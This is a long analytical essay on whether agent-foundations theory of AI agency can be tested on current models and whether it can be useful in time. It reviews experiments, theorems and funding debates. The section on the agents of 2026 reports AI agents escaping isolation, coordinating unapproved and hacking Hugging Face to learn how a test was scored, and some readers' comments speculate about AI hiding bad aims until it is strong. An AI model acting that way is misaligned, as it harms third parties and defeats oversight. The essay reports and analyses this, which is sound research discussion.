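Researchers who run an AI model can record every number it computes, restart it from the same point, change one thing and see how its behavior changes. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who also cannot fully explain how they form their aims. So if language models behave even partly like agents, theorists of agency have material to study that earlier generations lacked.

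In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he cannot usefully experiment on this material because existing models are "not displaying the phenomenon" he wants to understand. The anonymous critic wants theories of agency tested on people and present models, and suspects that Altair draws a sharp line between smart, agentic systems, which his theories would cover, and everything else.

Altair's own work makes such a line hard to draw. He measures optimization in bits and gives a positive score to a space probe rolling into a crater, so he could presumably also score a program that finds and repairs a fault in someone's code. He could answer that powerful agents differ in kind from weak ones, and that measurements of weak ones would mislead him. Someone who had only studied water between 20 and 80 degrees, for example, might wrongly conclude that ice sinks, because water in that range gets denser as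 it cools.

Readers of the 2026 post about continental philosophy had a similar disagreement. One thought that many theorists wrongly treat work on current systems as almost uninformative about superintelligence. This reader expected the form of superintelligence to depend on how people reach it, and distrusted claims about all possible minds. Another replied that an AI might invent entirely new kinds of AI, so today's systems may not resemble the ones that matter in the end. But an AI that designs its successor may fail to pass on its goals, a problem *Embedded Agency* calls robust delegation. Theorists would then still need to understand the AI that does the designing.

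### What the agents of 2026 changed

Altair published his essay in August 2025. By early 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the best models could complete about half of its test tasks that take a skilled person many hours. In August 2026 METR reported that the month before, during a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

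Whether this refutes Altair depends on what he meant by "the phenomenon". He is still right if he meant agents so powerful that nobody could stop them, since people discovered the attack and intervened. But if he meant systems that pursue an end by means nobody gave them, his premise looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Nobody had authorised the agents to cooperate or to attack a company, and they apparently did both because it helped them with something else. This is much like what we would expect to see from instrumental convergence, which is Altair's own example of what he wants to predict.

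However, the incident does not test any theory of agency. A theorist who expects all capable agents to seek information about their situation could have predicted it, but so could someone who thinks that language models imitate the many stories about hackers in their training data. To use such events as tests, a theorist would have to specify beforehand the conditions under which agents will cooperate.

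The incident does give theorists a problem to work on, because it is unclear whether the agent was each copy of the model or the whole group. The theories of composite agents that Ngo and *Hierarchical Agency* seek ought to predict, for example, whether such a group would keep the same aim if someone removed a third of its members. Engineers could test this with copies of a model in a closed simulation.

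### The questions from a lecture in Tokyo

One reader of the continental philosophy post had given a lecture on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, ending with a part called "Does any of this matter?" The lecturer had the impression that most of the field's programmes still study idealised agents like AIXI and have not caught up with deep learning. The lecturer argued that if the field's mathematics applies to any agent, theorists should be able to use it on the AI models available since 2022, and listed some questions they might answer.

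| Question | What the concept means | A difficulty in testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT use functional decision theory? | Choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor | The model has read the arguments about Newcomb's problem and can repeat them |
| Does ChatGPT use logical induction? | Giving probabilities to unproved statements so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money at limited risk | The definition concerns unlimited time |
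| Is Gemini an infra-Bayesian reasoner? | Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world | The tester needs cases where an ordinary Bayesian would act differently |
| Does Claude find natural abstractions in its weights, or in the game Minecraft? | Summaries of a system that many different minds would arrive at | The tester has to say in advance which summaries these are |
| Which "shards" formed during LLaMA's training? | Separate motives that different situations activate | Nobody has said exactly what a shard would look like inside a network |

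Some of these questions have no testable answer yet. A program could assign absurd probabilities for the first million days and still satisfy the definition of logical induction, provided it improved later. So no finite record of ChatGPT's behaviour could show that it isn't a logical inductor. To make the question testable, theorists would first have to prove how quickly a good reasoner must improve. The lecturer would have welcomed a negative result, since finding out why the mathematics doesn't help with real systems also seemed exciting.

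The lecturer knew of a few papers, but most of them only asked a language model what it would do in Newcomb's problem. A tester could instead give a model a real choice. Suppose two copies of a model must each either keep \$1 or send \$3 to the other, without communicating. If they always choose alike, both end up with \$3 by sending and \$1 by keeping. Functional decision theory therefore recommends sending, although each copy would gain another dollar by keeping if the other's choice were fixed. A merely generous model would also send the money, so the tester should also pair the model with an unrelated program whose choice doesn't depend on the model's. A model that sought only to maximize its own money and followed functional decision theory would send to its copy but keep the dollar when paired with the program.

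Another reader suggested analysing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose design and training method are public. This would help show how a model works internally, which its answers alone may not reveal.

### Predicting the output of random programs

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, made and tested a prediction about language models that concerns Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI. Ray Solomonoff devised the method in the 1960s. It considers the programs that fit the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Suppose that a 20-bit program prints 0101 and so on for ever, while a 30-bit program prints the same first ten digits and then only zeros. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only candidates, Solomonoff induction would assign a probability of about 99.9 per cent to the pattern continuing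 after those ten digits.

Nobody can run the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. But several theorists think language models approximate it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses this idea to explain why the models generalise so well, and to derive a method of choosing prompt examples by picking those the model currently predicts badly. Wyeth had co-written a paper that describes language models as such approximations, but had seen no convincing evidence that they are. He predicted that models trained on ordinary text would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs, and tried to disprove the idea.

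In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs. Wyeth adapted their software to produce 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones, and tested several sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on them without further training. He compared GPT-2 with a network he had trained for the task and with Markov models, which predict each digit from the last few. He scored each model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next digit, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives both digits a probability of 50 per cent scores about 0.69 per digit, and one that gives the correct digit 90 per cent scores about 0.11.

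The specially trained network did best, but only narrowly. Every version of GPT-2 easily beat the Markov models, even though the Markov models had learned from 10,000 other sequences of the same kind. The larger versions of GPT-2 had a slight advantage on long sequences but were not consistently better than the smaller ones otherwise. Wyeth had spent only a week on the project and had trained his own network for about a tenth as long as the original researchers trained theirs.

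This was a real test, because GPT-2 might have done no better than a Markov model. But its success does not show that language models work like Solomonoff induction. One reader pointed out that a method as crude as guessing rules at random until one fits might have done about as well. If a model can express a wide range of rules, simple ones take up most of the space it searches, so even random guessing will favour them. Wyeth himself was unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

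Researchers could run a stricter test by measuring how a model's total score on a sequence grows with the length of the program that produces it. If that program is $\ell$ bits long, Solomonoff induction's total score cannot exceed $\ell \ln 2$, however long the sequence is. For a 20-bit program, that limit is about 13.9. Wyeth used bounds of this kind only as a rough check.

They would also have to say which sequences they mean. For any program that predicts digits, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always prints the digit to which the first gives the lower probability. The predictor then gets every digit wrong, although the sequence comes from a fairly short program. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg generalises an argument of this type by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and questions whether the method is a good ideal for machine learning. Every language model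 is a program, so it cannot match Solomonoff induction on every sequence.

### Training on random computation

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) asked whether training on random computations helps a model predict ordinary text. He passed random strings through neural networks whose connections he had also set at random. The output is still partly random, but it contains patterns that a model can learn. Bloem proved that, under certain conditions, passing the output through further random networks produces a mixture that covers everything the previous one did, up to a constant factor. So he fed the output back in repeatedly and found that this improved the results.

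He then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on about 20 million of these sequences. The models had seen no real documents, but they predicted English and German text and computer code better than chance. They also beat a Markov model that used the same context, which suggests that they had learned more than which characters tend to follow one another. Larger models did better on the real data.

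Bloem also trained one of the models further, once on Wikipedia and once on the code of the Linux operating system. Each time it performed roughly as well as a model trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer training sequences. That figure excludes the 20 million artificial sequences from the first stage, so the method is worthwhile only if one model can be reused for many tasks. The models also failed at some simple puzzles. In one, six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need only half a bit per character, because it can work out every second group of six from the group before. Bloem writes that a truly universal model should have no trouble with this, and admits that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

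Here too the theory came first. Bloem used it to decide what kind of data to generate, and the models might have learned nothing useful from that data. Wyeth cites both studies in a comment under *Agent foundations* as evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but calls the case "very loose". Both studies are closer to learning theory than to agent foundations, because a system can predict very well without having goals.

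### When a predictor starts to act

A predictor can also become much less reliable once an agent uses it to make plans. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies an agent whose model is accurate on average for the situations in its training data. The agent's own choices then determine which situations it meets. An agent that searches for the best plan will tend to choose plans that its model overrates, and these often involve actions that the training data rarely covered.

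Suwandi proves a limit on how much the error can grow. Let $\eta$ be the average extra prediction error during training, $w$ the share of the true task among all the tasks in the mixture, and $\kappa$ a measure of how much more often the agent reaches certain situations than the training data did. The extra error on the true task is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}$$

Suppose that the training error is 0.001 bits, the task makes up one in 1,000 of the mixture, and the agent always takes an action that appeared one time in 100 in the training data. The limit is $100 \times 0.001 \times 1{,}000$, or 100 bits, which is 100,000 times the training error. The two rarities do not always multiply like this. If nothing the agent sees before its predictions reveals which task it faces, the task's rarity has no effect. But Suwandi proves that for infinitely many environments the error grows roughly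 as fast as the limit allows.

Suwandi also points out that papers describing language models as approximations to Solomonoff induction do not show that any model in use has a small enough $\eta$. Low error on unrelated text doesn't show this either, so a theorem about ideal agents doesn't apply to a language model just because the model predicts text well. Someone would have to measure the model's errors on the kind of interaction in question.

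### A theorem that general agents contain world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot be true of an agent that is good at a wide range of goals with many steps, at least under these assumptions:

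- The environment has a finite number of states, and its laws never change.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. This rules out the traps that Kosoy worries about.
- The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.
- For every goal that has up to $n$ subgoals, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Here $\delta$ is its failure rate.

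A world model in this sense is a list of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to work out this list just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.3, which the agent knows and we don't. We let the agent press either a red button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or a blue button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 2, the red option has a 38 per cent chance of success, so a perfect agent presses blue. If $k$ is 3, the red option has a 65 per cent chance, so it presses red. We can estimate from where the agent switches that the door opens about three times in ten, though we never saw anyone pull the lever.

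For a true probability $P$, the theorem limits the error of the estimate to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| True probability $P$ | Longest goals $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Making the goals 100 times as long reduces the error to a tenth. Even an agent that usually fails must know a great deal about its world if it can handle long enough goals. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so an agent may never have learned about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

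The method was tested on artificial agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. But every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate given by the formula.

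This experiment could have shown that the theorem is useless for agents that fall short of its assumptions, though no experiment could have refuted the theorem itself. The experiment does not show that the method would work on a language model acting in the real world, where researchers do not know the true probabilities and cannot list all the states.

The agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that Richens and colleagues can recover one from its behaviour alone. They say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A giant look-up table that handled every goal well would contain a world model in the same sense. The theorem therefore proves part of what Altair's team was looking for when it asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. A capable agent must have information about its world, but this information need not form a separate part that someone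 could find and inspect.

Richens and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but their result is about agents in general, whatever they are made of, so it fits the usual description of agent foundations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), from Altair's group, extends the result to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin between red and blue every time and reveal nothing. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues, each with only two alternatives, and gets an error that shrinks faster as the goals become longer.

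The extended theorem covers agents that cannot fully see their surroundings. Cifuentes finds it somewhat counterintuitive that even an agent to which all states look the same must know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After its first choice it can move at random and still do as well as possible, since there is no penalty for being slow. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes found this limit theoretically, but anyone applying the theorem to a real system must decide which kind of goal the system has.

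### Belief states in small transformers

Adam Shai and colleagues made a more detailed prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much of the past an observer has to remember to predict the future. An ideal observer of a process with hidden states tracks the probability of each state, and these probabilities make up its belief state.

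One process that Shai and colleagues studied produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who knows where a group begins and has seen only its first bit cannot predict the second better than chance, but must remember the first to predict the third. The theory therefore implies that a good predictor will represent a first bit of 0 differently from a first bit of 1, even though its next prediction is the same in both cases. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next bit, and found that its internal activity did distinguish such cases.

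Another process has three hidden states. The three probabilities in a belief state add up to 1, so each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Researchers can calculate which points an ideal observer could reach, and for this process those points form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the process, then looked for a linear rule that would turn the transformer's internal activity into points in the triangle. The rule reproduced the fractal, which had become clearer during training.

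This experiment gave its theory a better chance to fail than the others did, because the researchers could calculate the pattern without looking at a network, and the network could have arranged its activity in many other ways. But they used the expected pattern to fit their rule. Richens and colleagues warn that such methods can leave it unclear how much of a world model is in the network and how much the researchers' tool added. A simple linear rule can add less than a complicated one.

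In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and colleagues studied how a transformer computes its belief states. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from many earlier symbols at once. They found that the transformer carries out a restricted version of the ideal update that fits this design. The general theory predicted what the network would represent, but the details of the computation depended on the type of network.

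Both studies used small networks and artificial data, so they do not show that a large language model has a belief state about the real world. The theory is decades older than the dispute over agent foundations and describes observers, which need not have goals. It suggests a method for theorists of agency, who might calculate what an agent with a certain goal must keep track of and then look for it in a trained network.

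### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's work on natural abstractions comes closest to testing a concept from agent foundations on present AI systems. He suspects that very different minds would summarise the world in roughly the same way, so an AI would have concepts similar to human ones. If so, people could find those concepts in the AI and use them to tell it what they want.

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have defined one such kind of summary, which they call a natural latent. Suppose that someone tosses a bent coin 10,000 times and that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time in the long run. Alice sees the odd-numbered tosses and Bob the even-numbered ones. Each can estimate the coin's bias from 5,000 tosses with a typical error of

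$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.007$$

so they will nearly always agree to within 0.03. Once Bob knows the bias exactly, Alice's tosses tell him nothing more about his own. The bias is a natural latent because it meets both conditions: each part of the data is enough to work it out, and it accounts for everything that the parts have in common. The exact order of Alice's tosses fails the first condition, since Bob cannot work it out from his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two minds make the same predictions about the data and each has a summary that meets both conditions, either summary roughly determines the other.

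The theorem leaves open whether the world is full of such summaries and whether trained neural networks use them. In 2021 Wentworth simulated large random networks of variables with simple linear relations between them. He found that a short summary of one region captured nearly everything about it that mattered to distant regions. The result could have been different, so the simulation was a test of whether the world is full of such summaries, but it included no trained neural network and so could not test whether they use them.

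Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. That is roughly what Wentworth would expect. But image and language models scored about 0.16 on the researchers' own scale, where 1 means complete agreement, and the researchers were unsure whether to call this strong or weak. They also did not derive their hypothesis from Wentworth's theory or check whether the shared representations meet his two conditions.

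The failed product that the anonymous critic cites against Wentworth is little evidence either way. A better test would follow the example of Shai and colleagues. Researchers could build a simulated world whose natural latents they can calculate, train several different kinds of networks to predict it, and look for those latents inside the networks. If the networks predicted well but summarised the world in unrelated ways, that would count against Wentworth's claim about minds, even if his theorem were correct.

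## Whether the work can be useful in time

A correct theory of agents would do little for AI safety if it came after the systems it was meant to help with, or if engineers could make those systems safe without it. People who fund or direct research have to judge both possibilities years before anyone knows the answer, and several have published their reasoning.

### Open Philanthropy's review of five results

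In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Few people outside MIRI had the background to assess its research, so Open Philanthropy organised a review. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received four papers and one unpublished result. All but one were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute.

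Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. MIRI wanted to keep the unpublished result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

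The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". But a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar impressed its outside reviewer, and opinions on a draft by Kosoy varied widely. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading AI companies all use deep learning, so that outcome now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

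The review was less informative about the quality of the work. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence. Open Philanthropy had also asked for papers by newer staff, to find out what an additional researcher might contribute. A reader later objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another reader replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. Christiano was also the most optimistic of the four.

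Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000 for one year, partly because its assessment might be wrong and few other funders would support such work. It also wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It decided against giving \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) described the \$500,000 grant as its largest so far. The money was for a newer machine-learning agenda as well as for agent foundations.

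### What logical induction proves

The unpublished result was logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors made public in September 2016. It is probably the result people cite most often in defense of the field.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be equally certain of every theorem. But nobody has computed the digit of pi at position $10^{100}$, and although arithmetic determines it, a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted to know what makes such guesses good.

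"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price works as a probability. The market sets new prices every day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. The traders are all the programs that can decide reasonably quickly what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that none of these traders can exploit.

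Suppose the market prices a statement at 0.30 and its negation at 0.50. A trader can buy both for 0.80, and since exactly one of them is true, the pair will pay 1. The trader gains 0.20 without knowing which is true. If the market repeated this mistake every day, the trader would gain 20 in 100 days and keep gaining forever. A logical inductor therefore has to bring the sum of the two prices closer and closer to 1.

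The same requirement forces the market to learn patterns. If a fast program lists only theorems and the market keeps pricing them at 0.60, a trader can profit by buying each one and waiting for the proofs. A logical inductor must eventually price these theorems close to 1 on the day they appear, even if their proofs take much longer to find.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can do all this. Each day it considers a longer list of traders, calculates how they would respond to different prices, and chooses prices at which they can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and AI developers do not build systems with it. It also leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved. Other theorists have found it more useful. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, for example, later applied a similar idea to agents that make decisions with limited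 computing power.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with \$3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual rate. It did so partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, though it remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall. Logical induction helped persuade a funder that the field could produce good mathematics, but it did not show that the mathematics would make AI safer.

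### Dewey's estimate of ten per cent

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He began with the best case he could make for the research. People may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes powerful enough. Designers who cannot say how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. They should therefore first work out what good reasoning is, as a kind of basic science.

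Dewey agreed with much of this, but he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced systems, some early results should already apply to current ones. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the research, which he also counted against it. But he did not treat this as conclusive, because he believed that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory as a branch of philosophy, and few philosophers had noticed that either.

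He gave a mature theory about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. He halved that estimate because he expected other research to provide that help instead. He had most hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could make a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse.

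Dewey still wanted to fund some of the work because a ten per cent chance seemed worth paying for, especially since few others would pay. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. One reader answered that if a topic had a ten per cent chance of being decisive for humanity's survival, the right number of researchers was "as many as are available". Even if the two agreed on the probability, they could disagree about what else those researchers might achieve.

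Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that an advanced AI system could be worth running even if nobody had proved it safe or removed every bug. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. He was more worried about early decisions that look minor but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a decision by the designers of the C programming language, who in the early 1970s marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers still struggle with the resulting security holes. On this view, a theory is most valuable before engineers settle on a design.

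Another reader thought Dewey was asking too much of the theory by expecting it to describe a whole AI system. Engineers who write software with several processes running at once use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to specify that a process which needs a resource will eventually get it. This doesn't tell them how to build the rest of the program, but it helps them avoid one difficult class of mistakes. A theory of agents might help with part of an AI system in the same way.

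Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so they resemble the systems Dewey hoped for much more than they resemble anything in MIRI's agenda. Dewey was right about which kind of system would come first. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took steps their developers had not approved, so his hope that such training would also make AI safe is still in doubt.

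### Taylor's argument for acting early

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, had explained the reasons for this research some months before Dewey's essay. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended her account. She distinguished the reasoning that designers write into an AI system and understand from the reasoning that arises in its trained parts. AlphaGo's designers, for example, wrote the procedure that searches through possible moves in the board game Go, but whatever reasoning its trained network uses to suggest good moves arose in training.

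Taylor expected the first AI systems that could change the course of history to be good at choosing actions by their consequences. She argued that, by default, this ability would arise in the parts of a system that its designers do not understand, and would come with a more or less arbitrary goal that would probably conflict with human interests. MIRI hoped to discover the principles of such reasoning early enough for designers to build it into the parts they do understand.

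She conceded that nobody had clearly shown decision theory and similar topics to be the right way to find those principles. The choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

Her prediction has held up well. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but its ability to plan arises almost entirely inside the trained network. Companies have therefore been able to build capable agents without the theory, and theorists have missed the opportunity she described. Theorists now need either results that help people analyse trained networks or a later generation of systems that engineers design differently.

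### "Too slow" and "mistaken"

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) said that the alignment field, including prosaic alignment, was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It gave its judgement of agent foundations in particular that June, when it explained why the agent foundations team was leaving. By the end of the year MIRI was arguing that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI, though it still supported some alignment research.

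Research is too slow if it will finish after people need it, and mistaken if it would produce nothing useful even with unlimited time. Evidence about how fast companies are building more powerful AI bears only on whether the research is too slow. A failed search for a definition could support either judgement, because the researchers may need more time or there may be nothing to find.

The distinction matters for MIRI's own plan. MIRI hoped that governments would halt advanced AI development "for a very long time", which might give theorists decades. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism can therefore fund agent foundations without contradiction, so that researchers are ready to use that time. The pessimism also extends to prosaic alignment, so it is not by itself a reason to move researchers from theory to experiments.

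One researcher whom MIRI used to support thinks that when MIRI, which had pioneered the approach, more or less admitted defeat, many people wrongly concluded that any work of that kind was hopeless. MIRI's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive is not enough to support that conclusion.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Soares and others have argued that some research has to happen in sequence. Löb could not have proved his 1955 theorem without the methods that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and the five-and-ten problem depends on Löb's theorem. If a theory of agents needs a similar sequence of ideas, adding researchers will not let them work on the last idea before the earlier ones have been found.

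Suppose that $s$ years of the work must happen in sequence, and that $n$ researchers can share the remaining $w$ years of work equally. The total time in years is then

$$t = s + \frac{w}{n}$$

With $s = 10$ and $w = 100$, the result is as follows.

| Researchers | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |

If people will need the theory in 12 years, 100 researchers who start now will finish in time, but 1,000 who start three years from now will finish too late, after 13.1 years. A funder who waits for proof that the theory is necessary may therefore wait too long.

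But nobody knows how large $s$ is. If it is 30 and people need the theory in 12 years, even starting now is too late, unless governments delay that deadline. The argument also applies to any long research programme, so it can't show that this is the right one to start. It was more persuasive in 2013, when theorists could begin work but experimenters had no capable agents to study, than it is now, when both can begin.

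Whether people need the theory beforehand also depends on how AI systems become dangerous. A reader of Dewey's essay thought that if the systems improve gradually, engineers can test them and correct problems along the way, as they do with other software. Another replied that a system with bad aims might behave well while it depended on human cooperation, so engineers would see nothing to correct until it was too strong to stop. A third pointed out that if many AI systems were competing, one that expected to lose might act early and reveal its aims. These arguments bear on how likely early warnings are, but they don't settle whether people would understand a warning without a theory.

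### Manheim's defence

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) called MIRI's research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In 2023 Manheim defended the research against the objection that time was too short. He granted that investment in agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that neglecting more urgent work would be foolish.

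He argued, however, that foundational research already helps prosaic alignment. Many researchers who study machine-learning systems are investigating problems that theorists identified years earlier, and policymakers have used the theorists' arguments too. Dewey had similarly noticed in 2017 that university researchers were taking up MIRI's work on corrigibility. This is good evidence that the field has produced useful concepts. It is weaker evidence that the more mathematical part is useful, since Dewey contrasted the interest in corrigibility with the lack of interest in MIRI's theories of ideal reasoning.

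Manheim also thought that powerful AI might take longer than many people expected. If it comes very soon, every approach is less likely to succeed, so a funder should give some weight to futures where slower research has time to produce results. He doubted that prosaic methods would work on systems far more capable than any person, even if they controlled systems of roughly human ability for a decade or two. Theorists could use that time to prepare. One mathematician similarly describes alignment as a series of waves, in which solving the present problem only gives people the chance to face the next.

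Finally, Manheim argued that supporting theory would take little away from experiments on language models, because those experiments no longer lacked money and not all theorists would be equally good at them. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* gives some reason to doubt this. It estimated that about 300 people were making AI more capable for every one working on its safety, and with so few safety researchers, even a small number of able people matters. A reader added that theorists are cheap to support because they don't need much computing power.

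He also thought that theory was unlikely to make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Ngo has since argued, in an August 2026 essay, *What just happened?*, that practical alignment research did so by helping the three leading AI companies advance towards general AI in the name of safety. But theory carries this risk too, because a theorem about the limits of planning, for example, can suggest a better way to plan. One of Manheim's readers had kept several ideas about agents private for more than a year because they might also help people build more capable agents.

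### Easy problems and castles in the clouds

By December 2024 Wentworth had lost hope that alignment would soon become a mature field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argued that most of its researchers were working on particular problems because those problems were easy, although humanity's survival probably depended on solving other problems.

He explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another kind of work. Bob chooses an easier problem and soon has results. He keeps his funding because anyone can see that he is making progress, but hardly anyone can tell whether it matters. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field are like Bob. Wentworth added that researchers who do glimpse a hard problem often flinch and return to an easier one. He proposed recruiting people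 with roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate.

One reader held almost exactly the opposite view of the field's history. This reader called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought alignment researchers' worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning models. Theorists had assumed unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and its world. Neural networks have neither, and people can examine and alter their insides. The reader argued that even accurate theoretical results could not have been put to use, and suspected that people stayed with the theory because it was fun or because they had already put years into it.

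Another reader wondered whether the two were discussing the same problem. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting people may do nothing about an AI system that can outwit everyone. If Wentworth cares only about such systems, success with chatbots won't impress him.

In a later review of Wentworth's post, a critic objected that Wentworth was trying to explain his opponents' disagreement by their mental weaknesses. The critic argued that much of what Wentworth called easy work was a sensible choice of problems on which progress was possible. A more favourable reviewer found Wentworth's description of flinching insightful but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

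Both Wentworth and the defender of experiments explain why people might choose a problem for bad reasons, but neither explanation shows that the problem is the wrong one. Wentworth admits that easy problems could be the right ones. His account of funding also applies to theorists, who can choose questions that lead to publishable theorems and avoid the harder question of what an agent is.

### If proofs become cheap

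On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that mathematicians had stated exactly long before the model existed.

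Agent foundations researchers have reported much less help so far. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a colleague of David Lorell said that Lorell tries to give a language model a task about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts, sometimes combined a few of them into a proof, and had greatly sped up the pair's programming. But they were almost always useless for anything new, because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When someone asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the answer was that the "jury's still out". Few people took part in the discussion, and it may soon be out of date.

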